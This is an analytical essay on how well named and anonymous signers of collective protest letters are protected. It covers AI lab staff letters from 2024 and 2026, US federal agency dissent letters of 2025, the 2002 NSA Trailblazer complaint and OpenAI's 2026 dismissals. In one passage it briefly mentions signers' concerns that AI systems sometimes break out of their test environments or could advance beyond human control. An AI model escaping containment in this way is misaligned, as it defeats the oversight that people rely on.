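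The anonymous signers at Anthropic are the least well hidden of the three groups with staff numbers. An Anthropic employee who is not on the named list has about a one in 40 chance of being an anonymous signer, roughly five times the chance for OpenAI staff in 2024. The large number of signers made each remaining employee more suspect. This probably harmed nobody, because the company's chief executive had also signed and Anthropic had no obvious reason to look for the anonymous signers. The figure for Google is an upper limit, because the signers are labelled "Google" and the whole company employs far more people than its AI laboratory.

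In July, Google's anonymous share was about twice OpenAI's, and with this many signers the gap is too large to be chance. It was probably higher in February, when about 225 of the 450 signers were anonymous and about 50 of the 450 came from OpenAI. Google's anonymous share would have been about 44% if all 50 were anonymous and about 56% if none were. So roughly half of Google's signers hid their names in February, when they were criticising a possible military contract, and about a third did in July, when they were asking the government for help alongside some of their own executives. The signers were not necessarily the same people, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much safer the July letter felt.

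The contrast is even sharper at OpenAI, where all four current employees who signed in 2024 did so anonymously, while 272 of 330 signed by name in 2026. By then OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity, published a policy against retaliation and backed the letter itself, so the larger number of signatures can't fully explain the change.

### The lone signers from small companies

Three of the anonymous signers came from smaller companies, one each from Mistral, Imbue and humans&, so each signer's protection depends on how many people work at their company. Any given employee has a 7% chance of being the signer at a company with 15 staff and a 0.25% chance at one with 400, which is much lower than the chance at Anthropic.

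The percentage understates the risk at the small companies. If one of them has 40 staff and one signer, the chance that a given employee signed is 2.5%, the same as at Anthropic. But a manager there can talk to all 40 people in a week and probably already knows which of them worry about AI. A manager at Anthropic would have to work through more than 5,000 people and would then find 128 signers, far too many to dismiss quietly.

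The organisers could have protected the three signers better by listing them all as "Anonymous, another AI company", much as statistical offices often merge categories that contain only a handful of people. The label would help most if it also covered companies where nobody signed. If it covered ten companies of 40 staff each, any one employee would have a 0.75% chance of being a signer (three in 400). If it covered only the signers' own three companies, the chance would stay at 2.5% (three in 120), though none of the three employers could be sure any longer that it had a signer. Readers would lose the names of three employers, which hardly matters in a list of 1,134.

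Five anonymous signers also left comments, which the site printed beside their labels. Any detail in a comment narrows the pool of people who could have written it, just as revealing a fact that few people know would. One commenter from Anthropic mentions talking to politicians, which most of the company's engineers presumably don't do, so the pool is probably much smaller than 5,000. Most anonymous signers seem to have avoided this risk, as about 2% of them commented, compared with 7.5% of the named signers.

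The 867 named signers include a few who gave only one name and one who appears as "Roon", a well-known OpenAI employee's social media pseudonym. According to thezvi's post, he submitted his real name and the organisers decided that it would be "cooler" to print the pseudonym. That was harmless here, but it shows how much control the organisers had over what appeared beside a signature. If they had mistakenly printed the name of someone who had asked to stay anonymous, they could not have undone the disclosure.

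### When the bosses sign too

Executives topped the July list, including Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman was not among the leading names, but he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly endorsed the letter, after it went live according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

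For Anthropic staff, Amodei's signature on the July letter reduced the risk more than the number of signatures did. The company had no wish to punish the signers, whereas the usual account of safety in numbers assumes an employer that wants to punish them but would do itself too much harm by punishing so many. A manager who disciplined an engineer for signing would have had to explain why the chief executive had signed the same text. The engineer would have been nearly as safe with ten other signatures as with a thousand, as long as Amodei's was one of them.

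The companies approved only the text, though, and some signers went well beyond it in their comments. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that his company may be making catastrophic risks from AI more likely by contributing to a race. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". The site has a notice that all comments are made in a personal capacity. A company can use the notice to distance itself from a comment without acting against the signer, but it offers the signer little protection if the company wants to act.

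Anthropic's leaders were the most prominent on the list, yet 128 of its signers were anonymous, a larger share than at OpenAI or Meta. Some may have wanted to hide their names from people other than their employer, such as clients, future employers or strangers online. The executives' endorsements also came too late to influence anyone who signed before launch day, although people who knew which executives had signed could guess that their company wouldn't object. No anonymous signer has publicly explained the choice.

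A boss's signature can pressure staff to sign as well as protect them. When about 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, the roughly 70 who hadn't signed stood out. In July 2026, by contrast, fewer than one in ten Anthropic employees and about one in thirty at OpenAI had signed by the first evening, so no one could infer anything from a missing name.

### Finding out where colleagues stand

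Several people signed partly to show colleagues and rivals what they thought. The February letter said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Reece, 2026). In July John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, in China and at the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

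Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a company's private survey finds that most of its researchers want to slow down. If only the executives see the result, each researcher may go on thinking they are in a minority. If the company emails the result to each researcher, they all learn the truth but may not realise that the others know it too. A public list of signatories removes this doubt as well, because anyone who reads it knows that colleagues can read the same list.

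Whether this helps depends on what the companies want. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down while its rival races. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so learning that the rival would like to slow down makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the race. But if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the company fears an AI it can't control, it would rather slow down whenever it expects its rival to do the same. It then lacks only confidence that the rival will slow down, and a public list of signatures can provide some.

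Klingner's hope makes sense in the case where racing alone is worth 2. The request to the government covers both cases, because an agreement with inspections and penalties would make racing alone less attractive. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to experts, companies want neutral guidance backed by a government, which could verify that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules.

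The February letter did not change the outcome in this way. Staff at each company learned that staff at the other objected to the same two uses, but OpenAI made its deal anyway. Only employees had signed, and they could show what they wanted, but the companies' leaders made the decision. The July list was better suited to the purpose because it included people who run the companies.

Neither list is a survey. By Trask's count, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the end of the first evening. The rest include people who disagreed, people who were afraid, and people who never heard about it, and a reader can't tell which are which. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. A junior engineer could therefore learn a good deal about what the company's leading scientists think but little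 about the views of the engineer's own immediate colleagues.

### How much the July letter disclosed

A statement that a thousand employees and several of their bosses are all willing to sign is unlikely to contain anything the bosses wanted to hide. For example, the July letter's central claim is that companies may be close to automating AI research. Anthropic had already published a similar warning in June, in which it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Nolan calls the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, went through the letter clause by clause in comments that thezvi reprints, and found it "softpedaling".

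Soares's best example is the phrase about buying time "to address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of AI systems that sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signers mean an AI that could replace humanity. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. thezvi agrees with Soares on the substance but thinks the organisers were right to leave out the word "stop", because it would have lost them many signatures.

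This ambiguity weakens the claim to have created common knowledge. If signers and readers understand the words differently, everyone now knows that a thousand insiders support having the option to slow down, but knows much less about why. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam, who had attacked the 2024 letter's demand for a right to disclose confidential information, signed the July letter by name while hoping that any new controls would not be "expansive or excessive". The right he objected to in 2024 would have benefited employees to their employers' disadvantage, and the July letter asks employers for nothing.

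Even so, the signatures make the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. One of the anonymous commenters from Anthropic wrote that many politicians still suspect the claims about AI are marketing, while the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. A company has an obvious reason to exaggerate how powerful its products are. An individual researcher has less reason to, and hundreds of researchers at competing companies signed. The companies' involvement partly undermines this advantage, because OpenAI helped with the language and a sceptic could therefore treat the letter as lobbying. thezvi notes that some critics did attribute it to profit.

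Here, the safer it is to sign, the weaker the signature is as evidence. When a boss has approved the text, an employee risks almost nothing by signing, so outsiders have less reason to think the employee feels strongly. An anonymous signature from someone whose company disapproves would be better evidence of strong feeling, but readers would have to trust the verifier that the person exists. The most persuasive signatures come from people who sign by name against their employer's wishes, and a movement that wants a thousand signatures can't count on getting many of those.

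Signers' comments partly make up for what the common text left out. Of the first 1,134 signers, 70 added one, and a few described what they see at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models do more of that work every month and have significantly increased the rate of progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, now gives Claude instructions instead of writing code. Both are first-hand accounts from identifiable people, though neither reveals a secret. A short text that everyone can accept, with optional comments, lets bolder signers take more risk without imposing it on cautious ones. The 2024 signers had no such option, so Kokotajlo had to take his claim about Bing to a newspaper separately.

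Readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether any of this would affect policy. One argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on the company's own management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return, and that the US government had little interest in ceding decisions to international bodies. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that credible public statements give officials cover to act. The February letter doesn't fit the first reader's theory well, since it was aimed at management and didn't prevent the deal. The petition for Altman's return put more pressure on management, though, because 91% of the staff signed it by name and threatened to quit, while only about 50 people at OpenAI signed the February letter.

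How safe a letter was to sign doesn't fully explain who signed it. Google had 191 signers on the first day of the July letter and almost 400 within days of the February one, even though the February letter was riskier to sign. Military use may have mattered more to Google's staff, or the organisers may have reached more of them. More than 560 Google staff signed a further letter in April.

### What happened to the signers

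There are no public reports of a company punishing anyone for signing "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI dismissed three of the letter's 272 named signers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the beginning of October, but CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company's stated reason was their handling of sensitive information.

The evidence for the February letter is weaker. The April letter is an indirect sign that Google had not publicly punished anyone for signing in February, because hundreds of its employees would probably have hesitated to sign if they had just seen colleagues lose their jobs for it. This doesn't rule out a manager quietly passing over one or two people. It also isn't evidence about OpenAI, where far fewer people signed in February and the company went on to do what they had asked it not to do.

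The July outcome is weak evidence that large numbers protect signers, because two of the main employers supported the letter. The February letter is a better test. Its signers opposed something their employers might want, nobody had approved the text, and the early signers could not know how many others would join. At least three of the seven named signers of the riskier 2024 letter also signed the July letter. Of these, Saunders and Ziegler are now at Anthropic, and Nanda is still at Google.

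Lists this long also make quiet retaliation easier to look for. One missed promotion among thirteen signers could have many causes, but with 867 public names, a researcher could compare the rates at which signers leave or are promoted over the next few years with the rates for colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that people who worry about AI are more likely to leave on their own, and it could not include the 267 who signed anonymously.

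## The US federal dissent letters of 2025: named and anonymous signers compared

In the summer of 2025, staff at five US federal agencies published letters opposing what the Trump administration was doing to their agencies. Employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, published the first in early June, and staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published theirs on 30 June. Letters followed from staff at the space agency NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and, on 25 August, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science helped with all five, according to Eos (2025).

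These letters are a harder test of safety in numbers than the AI letters of 2026, because some agency leaders wanted to punish the signers and did so openly. The federal government was the employer each time and the complaints were similar, but EPA fired signers, FEMA suspended them for eight months, and the other three agencies did almost nothing. Within EPA and FEMA, named and anonymous signers backed the same text, so any difference in how they were treated should come mostly from whether they gave their names.

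| Agency | Signers | Signed by name | What the agency did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | | | Put one signer on paid leave for about six months | Back at work |
| EPA | 278 at release, 620 three days later | about 170 | Put about 145 on leave, then fired 16 to 20 and suspended or reprimanded most of the rest | Appeals and lawsuits undecided |
| NASA | more than 280 | | Nothing | |
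| NSF | | | Nothing | |
| FEMA | 191 | about 35, of whom 14 were current staff | Put the 14 on paid leave | Back at work since 30 April 2026 |

The outcomes for NIH, NASA and NSF come from *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026), published by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that represents some of the fired EPA staff. PEER wants EPA to look like the exception, so it had little reason to search for less visible punishment at the other three agencies. Open dismissals there would probably have made the news.

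### Why the counts differ

Counts of the EPA letter's signers differ in large part because it stayed open for signatures. Kalkine Media's *EPA Staff Stand Up for Agency Mission in 'EPA Declaration of Dissent'*, a copy of the organisers' press release, gives 278 signers, more than 170 of them named. Physics World's *Tensions rise between US administration and science agencies* gives more than 400, again with 170 named. By 3 July the total was 620, including former staff, according to WBUR (2025). Most of the growth therefore seems to have been anonymous. EPA officials counted 215 names on the day after publication, but only 160 belonged to current employees.

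The number of people fired is harder to settle. EPA's largest union counted nine removals and six dismissals of probationary staff, who are still in the trial period of a federal job. But seven probationers have since sued, so the total must be at least 16. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), 22 senators put it at 20. They may have known of later firings, but they also wrote that EPA had suspended everyone else. That doesn't fit the union's count of more than 50 two-week suspensions without pay, or reports that many signers got only a reprimand, so the lower figure of 16 looks safer.

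Published counts of the FEMA letter's signers differ slightly, from 181 on the first day to 192 on the letter's own page, and counts of named signers range from 34 to 36. Eos's early report that FEMA had put 36 people on leave is a more serious discrepancy, because only 14 of the named signers still worked there, according to an Associated Press story in The Business Journal (2026). The early reports seem to have counted every named signer as suspended.

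### How EPA found the names, and why removing them failed

EPA could find most of its signers' names on a public website, many with job titles. Bogardus (2025), in *Inside EPA’s hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*, reconstructed what officials did next from emails that E&E News obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 July Helena Wooden-Aguilar, a senior official in the office that handles personnel, colour-coded the 215 names. Officials then separated out former employees, people the agency had already removed, union representatives, and names they couldn't match to anybody. They had the leave notices ready on 2 July and sent them on 3 July, the day before a public holiday.

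Stand Up for Science took the names down, and by the afternoon of 3 July its site listed all 620 signatories as anonymous, according to Eos' *Dissenting EPA Scientists Placed on Leave*. That same day Krysti Wells, another senior official, told colleagues about the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, which she had used to recover that morning's list of names and save it as a PDF. Michael Molina, a political appointee, replied "Well done" and wrote in another email that he had screenshots of every name on his phone.

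The organisers acted three days after publication, but even three hours might have been too late. Removing a name hides it only from people who have not yet seen the list, and an employer is likely to be among the first to look. Anyone can also copy the list, so withdrawing a name from "Pacing the Frontier", whose list is already on GitHub, would be just as futile.

Removing the names also made the letter less credible, because the public saw 620 identical anonymous entries instead of 170 names. EPA still had the full list. Removal may have spared some signers attention from strangers or future employers, but anyone who wanted protection from EPA itself had to choose anonymity before 30 June.

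Some signers compromised by giving only their initials, which disguise a person poorly. The union represents over 8,000 EPA employees, and there are 676 possible pairs of initials, so about 12 people would share each pair if they were spread evenly. Adding an office or a job title might narrow the pool to one. A union official told Inside Climate News, for *EPA Extends Leave and Demands Answers From Employees*, that EPA had also put people on leave who had never signed, because their initials or partial names resembled a signer's. The agency did not explain to Inside Climate News why the number on leave had risen. A partly hidden signature can therefore harm a colleague who didn't sign, and a label such as "EPA employee" would have been safer for both.

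### EPA's changing reasons

EPA said in its leave notices that it was investigating whether signers had used work time or equipment, and stressed that this was "not a disciplinary action", according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Employees Called on the Agency to Stop Undermining Public Health*. On the same day, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin accused the signers of using their official titles on a letter "riddled with misinformation". EPA didn't identify the misinformation.

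On 16 July the agency ordered everyone on leave to complete an online survey by 5 p.m. the next day. It asked whether they had signed during working hours and whether they had used government equipment. They could lose their jobs for refusing to answer or for not answering candidly. Investigators also searched their work computers and email accounts. The questions that became public covered only the signer's own conduct, not who else had signed.

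EPA's investigation seems to have found little. Two of the fired biologists, Alex Cole and Stephanie Eytcheson, say in their lawsuit that it cleared them of using work resources (Kaeding, 2026, *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings*). Both had signed on their personal phones outside working hours.

The objection about job titles does not apply well to at least one signer. Elin Warn Betanzo, an engineer who had helped uncover the lead poisoning in Flint, Michigan, sat part-time on a council that advises EPA on drinking water. According to her legal complaint, Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA* (2026), she signed without her council title, using a personal laptop and email address. EPA suspended her with the others, never interviewed her, and dismissed her from the council in January 2026. This is her account, and EPA may dispute parts of it in court.

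When EPA eventually fired permanent staff, it charged them with "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee". Bogardus (2026), in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, quotes a decision stating that such conduct hurt morale and caused disharmony. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer who isn't acting for the signers, called the charge potentially very broad. The charge is useful to an employer in EPA's position because it can apply even to staff who didn't use a work laptop.

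### Who lost their jobs

The EPA letter had more than 100 named signers, the number that was enough to protect petitioners in Breuer's hypothetical firm, but the agency didn't need to fire them all. It put about 145 people on leave at full pay for about eight weeks, which adds up to some 22 years of salary. Some then returned with no penalty or a letter of reprimand, more than 50 lost two weeks' pay (about 4% of a year's salary), and roughly one in nine lost their jobs.

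EPA dismissed 16 of 145 people, an average risk of 11%, but the risk was far from even. Probationary staff generally can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the federal body that hears challenges from dismissed civil servants. The seven probationers who sued argue that EPA picked them for this reason, according to *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026). Their work doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Cole had received a performance award and Eytcheson's acting branch chief had called the agency "extremely lucky" to have her.

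EPA also fired staff with full protection, on the ground that they held public-facing jobs. According to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB*, EPA wrote in a termination notice that such roles require "alignment with the agency's communication strategies". PEER's general counsel called this an excuse. The six people from this group who appealed had 10 to 40 years of service and included an epidemiologist, an attorney and a coordinator of hazardous waste clean-ups. The number of signers who kept similar jobs isn't public, so it is hard to tell whether EPA applied the criterion consistently.

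Union representatives who signed the same letter did much better. EPA either left them off the leave list or quickly took them off it. Rapp-Tully explains that the law gives union officials extra protection when they speak on behalf of employees. Mike Pasqua, one of these representatives, emailed the letter to Zeldin.

If an employer goes looking for probationers, one on a list of 160 signers is about as exposed as one on a list of ten. Signatures from permanent colleagues may give the list more weight in public, but they don't lower a probationer's risk. Signatures from more probationers would lower it only if EPA had a limit on how many of them it would fire, and nothing suggests that it did.

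### The legal advice and the appeals

EPA's lawyers had advised against punishing the signers. On 1 July 2025 Justina Fugh, who runs the agency's ethics office, wrote that they were "simply exercising their first amendment rights" and saw no breach of the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by government workers. The next day Nate Nichols, an employment lawyer at the agency, advised against any personnel action. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning*, reports that his email reached several political appointees that night. The leave notices went out the following afternoon.

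Nichols relied on *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. As he summarised it, the First Amendment protects a government employee who speaks as a private citizen about a matter of public concern, as long as the speech doesn't interfere with the employee's job. The letter stated that its signers had written it in a personal capacity and on their own time. He thought the letter met the test if that was true. He repeated the warning on 28 August, and EPA fired Cole and Eytcheson the next day.

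The emails became public in March and April 2026. EPA answered that Nichols had given preliminary, staff-level advice about the signers as a group, not about any particular person, and that the advice concerned the risk of a lawsuit, not whether the agency would lose. The last point has some merit, since a lawyer can warn against an action that a court would later allow. Rapp-Tully also notes that EPA's leaders may have received other advice. Still, the phrase "likely protected speech" in the agency's own emails is awkward for EPA, and she expects it to help the fired staff.

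Six permanent employees appealed to the MSPB in early December 2025. They allege violations of free speech, retaliation for their perceived politics, and harsher punishment than other signers received for the same act. Their appeals were still pending in May 2026, and no decision has become public since. Brad Moss, a lawyer who has represented federal whistleblowers, told E&E News that signers would struggle to get a remedy because the administration had crippled the board.

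The probationers had to go to court instead. All seven sued in Washington, D.C., and Illinois on 30 June 2026, exactly a year after the letter, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*. Betanzo had filed in Michigan eight days earlier. Each suit asks for reinstatement and back pay.

Meanwhile, EPA ended most of its union contracts after an executive order by President Trump, so the union could no longer use its main tool, grievances, to contest the suspensions. The union sued at the end of September 2026, claiming that EPA ended the contracts partly to make it easier to discipline the letter's signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). The order ended contracts at dozens of agencies, so the letter can't be the whole explanation.

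The fired staff have gone without their federal salaries for more than a year, whatever the courts decide. Private-sector employees would start from a weaker position because the First Amendment restrains only the government, though labour law gives them some protection when they act together.

### FEMA: fourteen names and about 155 secrets

FEMA staff published the Katrina Declaration almost two months after EPA suspended employees who had signed its dissent letter. Only 18% of the 191 FEMA signers gave their names, compared with about 61% of the first 278 EPA signers, and most of those named at FEMA had already left the agency. Stand Up for Science's *The FEMA Katrina Declaration* (2025) attributes the anonymous signatures to a "culture of fear and suppression". The EPA suspensions are the most likely cause of the drop, but FEMA had also lost a third of its full-time staff that year, which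 alone may have made employees feel less secure.

The day after publication, FEMA put the 14 current employees on paid leave. Two of them were working on the recovery from the July floods in Texas. The House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) complained in a letter to FEMA's leaders that the notice told the employees to contact nobody at the agency and to keep the matter as confidential as possible.

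FEMA's investigators then tried to identify the anonymous signers, a group EPA had mostly ignored. In September and October they questioned the named signers about who had signed anonymously and who had circulated the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Is Questioning Staff Who Signed Whistleblowing Letter* (2025). They said anyone who failed to cooperate could lose their job and told people not to bring a lawyer. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) said FEMA had also pushed employees to sign non-disclosure agreements before the interviews.

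Letters that mix named and anonymous signatures have a weakness, because the named signers tend to have recruited some of the others. An employer that can't trace an anonymous signer can pressure the named signers for the name. Suppose three of them know that a colleague signed, and each has a 5% chance of revealing the name under threat of dismissal. The anonymous signer has about a 14% chance of exposure. If all 14 named signers know, the chance is about 51%. Signers can reduce this risk by sending their names directly to an outside organiser and telling nobody at work, but a letter that nobody mentions at work will attract few signers.

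There are no reports that any of the 14 gave a name. FEMA sent one of them a termination notice in mid-November but withdrew it on appeal. Cohen's *Suspended FEMA workers who criticized Trump administration got their jobs back* reports that career managers then closed the investigation and told all 14 to return, and that a supervisor told one that they hadn't followed policy but were "protected by the whistleblower act". On 1 December, hours after CNN reported the reinstatement, political leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, sent all 14 home again, saying bureaucrats had acted without authority.

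The 14 returned to work permanently on 30 April 2026. By then President Trump had dismissed Kristi Noem as secretary of the department and replaced her with Markwayne Mullin. At Mullin's confirmation hearing, Senator Andy Kim pressed him about the suspended workers, and Mullin called retaliation against whistleblowers unlawful. In total, the government paid the suspended workers about nine years' worth of salaries for time they were not allowed to work.

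### Whether anyone traced an anonymous signer

There is no public record of EPA or FEMA identifying or disciplining anyone who signed fully anonymously. EPA officials set aside the names they couldn't match. The closest to an exception are the people who signed with initials, which revealed part of their names.

The anonymous signers were also a small share of the people who could have signed. Of the EPA letter's 620 signers, 170 were named. The other 450 or so included some former staff, but even if all of them were among the 8,000 people the union represents, the chance that any one unnamed employee had signed would be about 6%. The letter gave EPA few clues to who they were, since it criticised policies the agency had announced itself. The FEMA letter had more detail, including a claim that a new spending rule had delayed flood help by up to 72 hours, but many people across the agency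 would have known about that.

Quiet retaliation against anonymous signers is as hard to rule out here as it was at OpenAI in 2024, because EPA searched the mailboxes of about 145 people, many of whom must have discussed the letter with colleagues. But a few hidden cases wouldn't change the overall pattern. EPA acted against nearly every current employee who signed by name and, as far as is known, against none of several hundred who signed anonymously.

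### How far the comparison goes

Across the five letters, publishing a name seems to have made punishment possible, and leaders then decided whether to punish. NIH left most signers alone. FEMA's reversal is the best evidence that leaders' choices mattered, because the signers, the letter and the law stayed the same while the people in charge changed. But hurricane season was approaching and the agency wanted its staff back, so the new secretary's views may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

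The number of signers didn't deter EPA, whose leaders wanted a smaller agency. They announced the closure of its research arm on the same day they sent out the survey. An employer that is already cutting staff loses little by suspending 145 of them, and may even welcome a few resignations. An AI company competing for a small number of researchers would lose much more by suspending signers.

Signing as a group may have limited the firings, since about nine in ten of those suspended kept their jobs and a lone critic might have had worse odds. Legal rights explain the pattern at least as well. Most people who could appeal got a suspension or less, though nine permanent employees were fired, so appeal rights reduced the danger without removing it. Comparing the five letters can't separate the two explanations, because none of them involved someone protesting alone.

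The texts differed too. FEMA's signers addressed Congress directly and cited the statutes they thought the administration was breaking, so their letter was closer to a classic whistleblower complaint. EPA's signers addressed Zeldin, with copies to Congress, and much of their letter argued about policy. This difference may have made FEMA's career managers more willing to apply whistleblower law, but the department's political leaders overruled them.

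Comparisons with private companies also have to account for how much outsiders can see. A journalist could request by law the emails that showed the officials colour-coding names and searching web archives. Private companies have no duty to release such emails, so outsiders would usually learn of a similar search only through a lawsuit or a leak.

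## Small expert groups under suspicion: the NSA complaint of 2002 and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

The anonymous signers at EPA and FEMA could hide among thousands of colleagues with similar complaints, but specialists who object to something few people understand have few colleagues to hide among. Two small groups of specialists came under suspicion after the press published secrets: four critics of a project at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and three safety researchers at OpenAI. Both groups deny having been the source. The NSA critics had complained jointly and in confidence in 2002, and that complaint may have led investigators to them. The OpenAI researchers, dismissed in 2026, had signed the same petition as hundreds of their colleagues, and no evidence suggests that they were dismissed for signing it.

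### The complaint about Trailblazer

In the late 1990s the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, needed a better way to find useful messages in fast-growing internet traffic. A small team there built a system called ThinThread. Edward Loomis, who ran the research centre responsible for it, worked on it with the mathematician William Binney and the analyst Kirk Wiebe. The NSA's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger project that relied on outside contractors. By most estimates it cost over $1 billion before the agency abandoned it in 2006.

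Binney, Wiebe and Loomis retired in the autumn of 2001. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, told the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, that Trailblazer was wasting money. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but gave the inspector general's staff information and documents. The signers had already left their posts, so only Drake, a witness, had a job to lose. The "Right to Warn" letter followed a similar pattern, as former employees gave their names and most current ones withheld theirs.

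The complaint was confidential but not anonymous, so the auditors knew all four names and could ask them follow-up technical questions. They finished their report in December 2004 and largely agreed that the NSA was using its money inefficiently. The public got a heavily censored version in 2011, which recorded that NSA staff had asked the auditors not to identify them because they feared reprisals.

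### From complainants to suspects

On 16 December 2005 The New York Times reported that the NSA had been eavesdropping on people in the United States without court warrants. The 2002 complaint was about the money spent on Trailblazer, but its signers had also objected to the warrantless surveillance. Binney believed that the agency had reused parts of ThinThread without the privacy protections his team had built in, and Roark had taken her concerns about the programme to officials and members of Congress. If investigators asked around the agency about who disliked the programme, the signers' names would probably have come up.

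The Justice Department opened a leak investigation within weeks. On 26 July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and in November they searched Drake's.

John Crane, then a senior official in the inspector general's office whose duties included protecting whistleblowers, has alleged that his own office gave the complainants' names to the Justice Department. Mark Hertsgaard published Crane's account in 2016, in the book *Bravehearts* and in The Guardian. Crane says that after the Times story the office's top lawyer, Henry Shelley, wanted to hand over the names. Crane objected that this would break the law, because an inspector general may reveal who complained without that person's consent only if it is unavoidable during an investigation. He came to believe that Shelley had disclosed the names anyway. He also alleges that the office improperly destroyed records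 that could have helped Drake defend himself.

Shelley said he was confident of being cleared. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane's allegations were true. That finding is the threshold for ordering an inquiry, so it doesn't prove that anyone passed on the names. Since the four had also made their views known elsewhere, the FBI could have found them without help.

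If Crane is right, though, signing together made the damage worse. The file contained four names and led to a fifth person, so whoever had it could identify the whole group. Being a witness instead of a signer didn't protect Drake, because the auditors had dealt with him too. The group could have reduced this risk by having a lawyer submit the complaint and hold the names. The auditors would have had to send questions through the lawyer, which is slow, but the office would have had no list to pass on.

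| Person | Part in the 2002 complaint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| William Binney | Signer | FBI searched his home; no charges |
| Kirk Wiebe | Signer | FBI searched his home; no charges |
| Edward Loomis | Signer | FBI searched his home; no charges |
| Diane Roark | Signer | FBI searched her home; she refused to testify against Drake; no charges |
| Thomas Drake | Witness | FBI searched his home; he left the NSA in 2008; prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour |

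The table makes the four signers' treatment look milder than it was. They spent years not knowing whether prosecutors would charge them, and several went to court to get their computers and papers back. Binney and Wiebe have said that they lost their security clearances and, as a result, their consulting work.

Drake came off worst, although he hadn't signed. This was partly because he had, on his own, been in contact with a reporter at The Baltimore Sun, which published critical articles about the NSA's management in 2006. He says he gave the reporter nothing classified, and prosecutors didn't charge him with leaking to the Sun or the Times. Five of the ten charges were for illegally keeping national defence information, and the others were for obstructing the investigation and lying to the FBI. Drake said some of the papers at his home were left over from his work with the inspector general's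 staff. By July 2011 he was working in an Apple Store. That month the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and criticised the government for leaving his case unresolved for so long.

The investigators had begun with the Times story, and there is no public evidence that any of the five was a source for it. The reporters wrote that they had spoken to nearly a dozen current and former officials. Thomas Tamm, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Newsweek in 2008 that he was one of them. He had learned of the programme through his own job and had nothing to do with the Trailblazer complaint. The FBI searched his home too, but the Justice Department never charged him.

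### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes what followed. The model reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but lets people see less of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. In September its security staff called Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It dismissed all three on 1 October.

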